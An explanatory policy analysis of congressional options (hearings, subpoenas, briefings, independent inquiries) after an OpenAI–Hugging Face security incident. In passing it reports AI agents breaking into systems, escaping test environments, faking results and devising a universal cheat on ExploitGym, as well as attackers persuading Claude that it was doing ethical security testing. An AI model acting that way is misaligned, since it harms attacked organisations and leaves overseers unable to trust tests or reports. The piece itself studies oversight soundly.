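Hakeem Jeffries, the Speaker-designate, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, made a similar promise, and Kim wanted Huang and two cabinet secretaries to testify under oath. Casar and Becca Balint, another signer of the Speaker letter, also responded to the reinstatement. These statements don't commit Democrats to a hearing on the break-ins, because Jeffries's was about Nvidia and Garcia's warning was general.

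Republicans acted before January in the Nvidia case. Huang was due to give a transcribed interview on 1 December to three Republican-led House committees, on intelligence, foreign affairs and competition with China. Transcribed interviews are private, and the signers wanted public hearings with Altman and Amodei. Still, Republican chairs in the same House were prepared to question the head of a major AI company when they thought national security was at stake. They may have seen the export of advanced chips as a clearer threat than a test that went wrong, or found it easier to assign to a committee.

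In January the signers will no longer need Johnson's help to get a hearing. The senior minority member of a panel usually becomes its chair when control changes, so Ramirez, if she keeps that post, is in line to lead the cybersecurity subcommittee that Ogles chaired. With the support of the full committee's chair, she could then call the hearing that she and Casar asked Johnson to arrange.

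## Would sworn testimony reveal what written answers have not?

Sworn testimony from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei would probably reveal more about what people at their companies knew and decided than about what the models did. The logs are the best evidence of the models' actions, and a chief executive is unlikely to have read them. But only Altman can say when he first heard about the warnings inside OpenAI, and someone has to explain why the company resumed its tests on 7 July.

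### The argument for questioning them

The letter to Johnson gave no reason for choosing hearings, but the consumer group Public Citizen had come closer to explaining why in late July. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, J.B. Branch (2026), the group's director of federal AI policy, argued that the break-in resulted from OpenAI's choices about what to build, how to test it and which safeguards to leave off. He wanted Congress to hold hearings immediately and obtain all relevant incident reports and technical findings. He was especially interested in the days between Hugging Face repelling the attack and OpenAI noticing it.

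Branch wrote that these choices "presumably landed on Altman's desk", and the case for calling a chief executive depends heavily on that assumption. Altman is the right witness if he approved the tests. If nobody consulted him, that would also be worth knowing, but the committee would then need to question someone else.

The next day more than 40 organisations and several academics signed Public Citizen's open letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The signers included Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi and many climate groups. They argued that voluntary commitments can't compel companies to take part, guarantee independent evaluation or hold anyone accountable. This is mainly an argument for regulation. They asked for an investigation but did not say what Congress might find that OpenAI's own review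 would miss.

Hearings allow faster follow-up than letters. Casar took more than three weeks to follow up on his first questions, but in a hearing a member can challenge an evasive answer within seconds, in front of cameras. Lying to a committee is also legally riskier than misleading individual members in a letter.

Sworn testimony might still reveal little, because a chief executive may not know the technical facts and many members use their few minutes to make a speech. Nobody seems to have published an argument against calling the executives. OpenAI came closest when it responded to Josh Hawley's complaint that Altman had declined to testify on 30 September. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the company said it had received the invitation only on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and it pointed to "dozens of meetings in recent weeks"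 with members of both parties.

Five days is short notice for a chief executive. But private meetings leave no public record, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone asked OpenAI about the earlier warnings.

### Altman and Amodei in the Senate

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. The transcript, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2023), lists two other witnesses, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and frequent critic of the industry. Marcus showed how useful an independent expert can be when he pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear about AI, and Blumenthal gave Altman another chance to answer. Altman then said that the industry could do significant harm to the world, but SecurityWeek reports that he mostly avoided specifics.

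Altman then proposed a new agency that would block models able to "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy themselves and escape. Senators from both parties supported the idea of an AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but Congress did not create one.

In July 2023 Amodei appeared before the same subcommittee with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. He warned that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks, and he called for a system of testing and auditing.

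When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he faced what Fortune (2025) called "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers". Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* that he and three other technology executives urged a hands-off approach. Altman said it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a company released a powerful model. Two years earlier, he had made a licensing agency his "number one" recommendation, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. Senator John Curtis of Utah used part of his time to promote his state to Altman as a site for AI infrastructure, and his office published the exchange as *Senator emphasizes Utah as a destination for AI infrastructure*.

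These hearings are an imperfect test because they were about policy rather than a particular failure. They did put Altman's views on the public record, which made his reversal easy to demonstrate. None of the three is known to have uncovered a safety failure at either company.

### Who came on 17 December 2025

In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 targets, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Soon afterwards, on 26 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Amodei to testify three weeks later about the attacks. The committee also invited Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, and Eddy Zervigon, who runs the security company Quantum XChange, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*.

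Amodei did not appear. The official record, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), instead lists Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. Google sent Royal Hansen, a vice president. Only Zervigon came in person. The fourth witness was Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor. Neither company appears to have publicly explained its substitution, and there is no sign that the committee tried to subpoena either chief executive.

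All four witnesses testified under oath. Graham was arguably better placed than Amodei to answer technical questions. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked Graham why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice the attack. Graham said the attackers had hidden their location behind a private network, split the work into steps that looked harmless, and convinced Claude that it was doing ethical security testing.

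The answer was clear, but part of it was already in the committee's invitation, which drew on Anthropic's published report. Magaziner had spent much of his time on the sale of Nvidia chips to China. After one follow-up he moved on to regulation, without asking which warning signs Anthropic had missed. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, learned a little more by asking whether a person or software had found the attack. Graham said automated detection had triggered a human investigation.

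Other members asked about immigration, data centres and the electricity grid. Several times Graham or Hansen said a colleague would know more. Delia Ramirez, who later co-led the letter to Johnson, submitted a statement about the Department of Homeland Security's surveillance of immigrants and dissenters. The statement did not mention the attack. Graham received one written question afterwards, about quantum computing, and in reply he mostly repeated the recommendations from his testimony.

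If Anthropic sent Graham again, members could probably get good answers about how it runs hacking tests. They would have more trouble finding out what Amodei knew, or why the company gave too little attention to the security of those tests.

### Microsoft's president after an official investigation

The same committee had a more productive session with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on 13 June 2024. Chinese hackers had broken into senior US officials' email accounts the year before. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a Department of Homeland Security panel, had already investigated and blamed a series of security failures and an "inadequate" security culture at Microsoft, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Grill Microsoft President Over Cybersecurity Failures*. The House Homeland Security Committee (2024) invited Smith to give the company's perspective on the board's report.

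Smith answered questions for more than three hours. He accepted responsibility for every issue in the report "without equivocation or hesitation", according to The Star's *Microsoft faces heat from US Congress over cybersecurity* (2024). He also described plans to make security part of performance reviews across the company. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) notes that he deflected some of the criticism. Both the apology and the plans were already in the written testimony he had submitted two days earlier, *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (2024), so the prospect of a hearing may have mattered more than the questions.

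The most damaging new allegation that day came from outside the hearing. A former employee claimed that Microsoft had ignored his warnings about a weakness that led to the SolarWinds hack of 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith acknowledges past security failures, outlines new initiatives* (2024). The House Homeland Security Committee's *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2024) shows that the committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, entered a ProPublica article into the record.

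Smith's hearing worked fairly well because an official board had already published its findings, so members could question him about them without having to establish the basic facts. No such board appears to have investigated the 2026 incidents, and the Trump administration dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board's members in January 2025.

Hawley's hearing had the opposite problem. METR's Chris Painter presented independent findings, but nobody from OpenAI was there to respond to them. His main figures had also been public for five weeks. Liu reports that Painter spoke of about 10,000 agents, while Wijk and colleagues had written of tens of thousands. Painter may have been using a narrower count, but the written report is probably the safer source for details like this.

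### Subpoenas, briefings and outside investigators

A committee could subpoena documents that employees wrote before they knew how serious the problem was, such as OpenAI's internal messages about the alert of 27 June. Testimony from memory and answers drafted by lawyers are not good substitutes for those messages.

A committee that subpoenaed the logs would need outside technical help to understand them. Even the METR and Redwood investigators needed AI agents to help them read the transcripts. The committee could, however, read a few hundred emails itself.

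Closed briefings are better for information that would be dangerous to publish. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Homeland Security Committee's staff separate classified briefings on their new models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. At another briefing that month, members saw how AI models with their safeguards bypassed could help people carry out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called the demonstration "very scary", and a committee couldn't responsibly hold it in public.

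The public learned little about the two company briefings beyond a committee aide's general description. CyberScoop had to rely on unnamed attendees for its account of a later closed meeting with Anthropic. A company can also choose what to present at a briefing, and few people would be able to tell if it left something out.

An independent investigation could reveal the most about the models. People often compare the idea to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes, can demand evidence and publishes the probable cause. METR wants outside experts to lead or review inquiries into the worst AI incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers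 acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results. Investigators who can rerun a model can test explanations for its behaviour, which isn't possible with only testimony or documents.

The brief investigation at OpenAI gives some idea of what sworn testimony could reveal. Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents developed a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, which a chief executive would be unlikely to volunteer or even know. The AI commentator thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found this independent account far more revealing than OpenAI's own. He complained that the company had left most of the important questions unanswered and shown little self-reflection about its decision making and safety culture. But the investigators did not study the company's decisions either.

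Opinions also differ about the terms OpenAI set. Redwood Research called the exercise an excellent precedent. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms "extremely restrictive". The reader wanted companies to allow "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", and thought Congress should consider requiring it after serious incidents.

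Different methods suit different open questions:

| Open question | Most promising way to answer it |
|---|---|
| Had employees warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring? | Subpoena the messages, then question the executives under oath |
| Why did OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June? | Interview the people on call, with their messages to hand |
| Why did Mythos 5 accept that it was in a simulation? | Let independent investigators rerun the model |
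| Which of the agents' attack methods still work? | Hold a closed briefing |
| Did Irregular's fault affect any other clients? | Subpoena Irregular's records |
| Will the companies stop pursuing self-improving AI until they have guardrails? | Ask each chief executive in public |

Only the first and last of these questions clearly need a chief executive, and the first also needs documents. If members already had the messages, they could ask Altman about a specific warning on a specific date, and he would find it much harder to answer in generalities. For Anthropic, METR's investigation could provide some of the evidence for such questions once it is public. No outsider is known to have examined OpenAI managers' decisions in comparable depth, so it would help a committee to get the documents before calling Altman.
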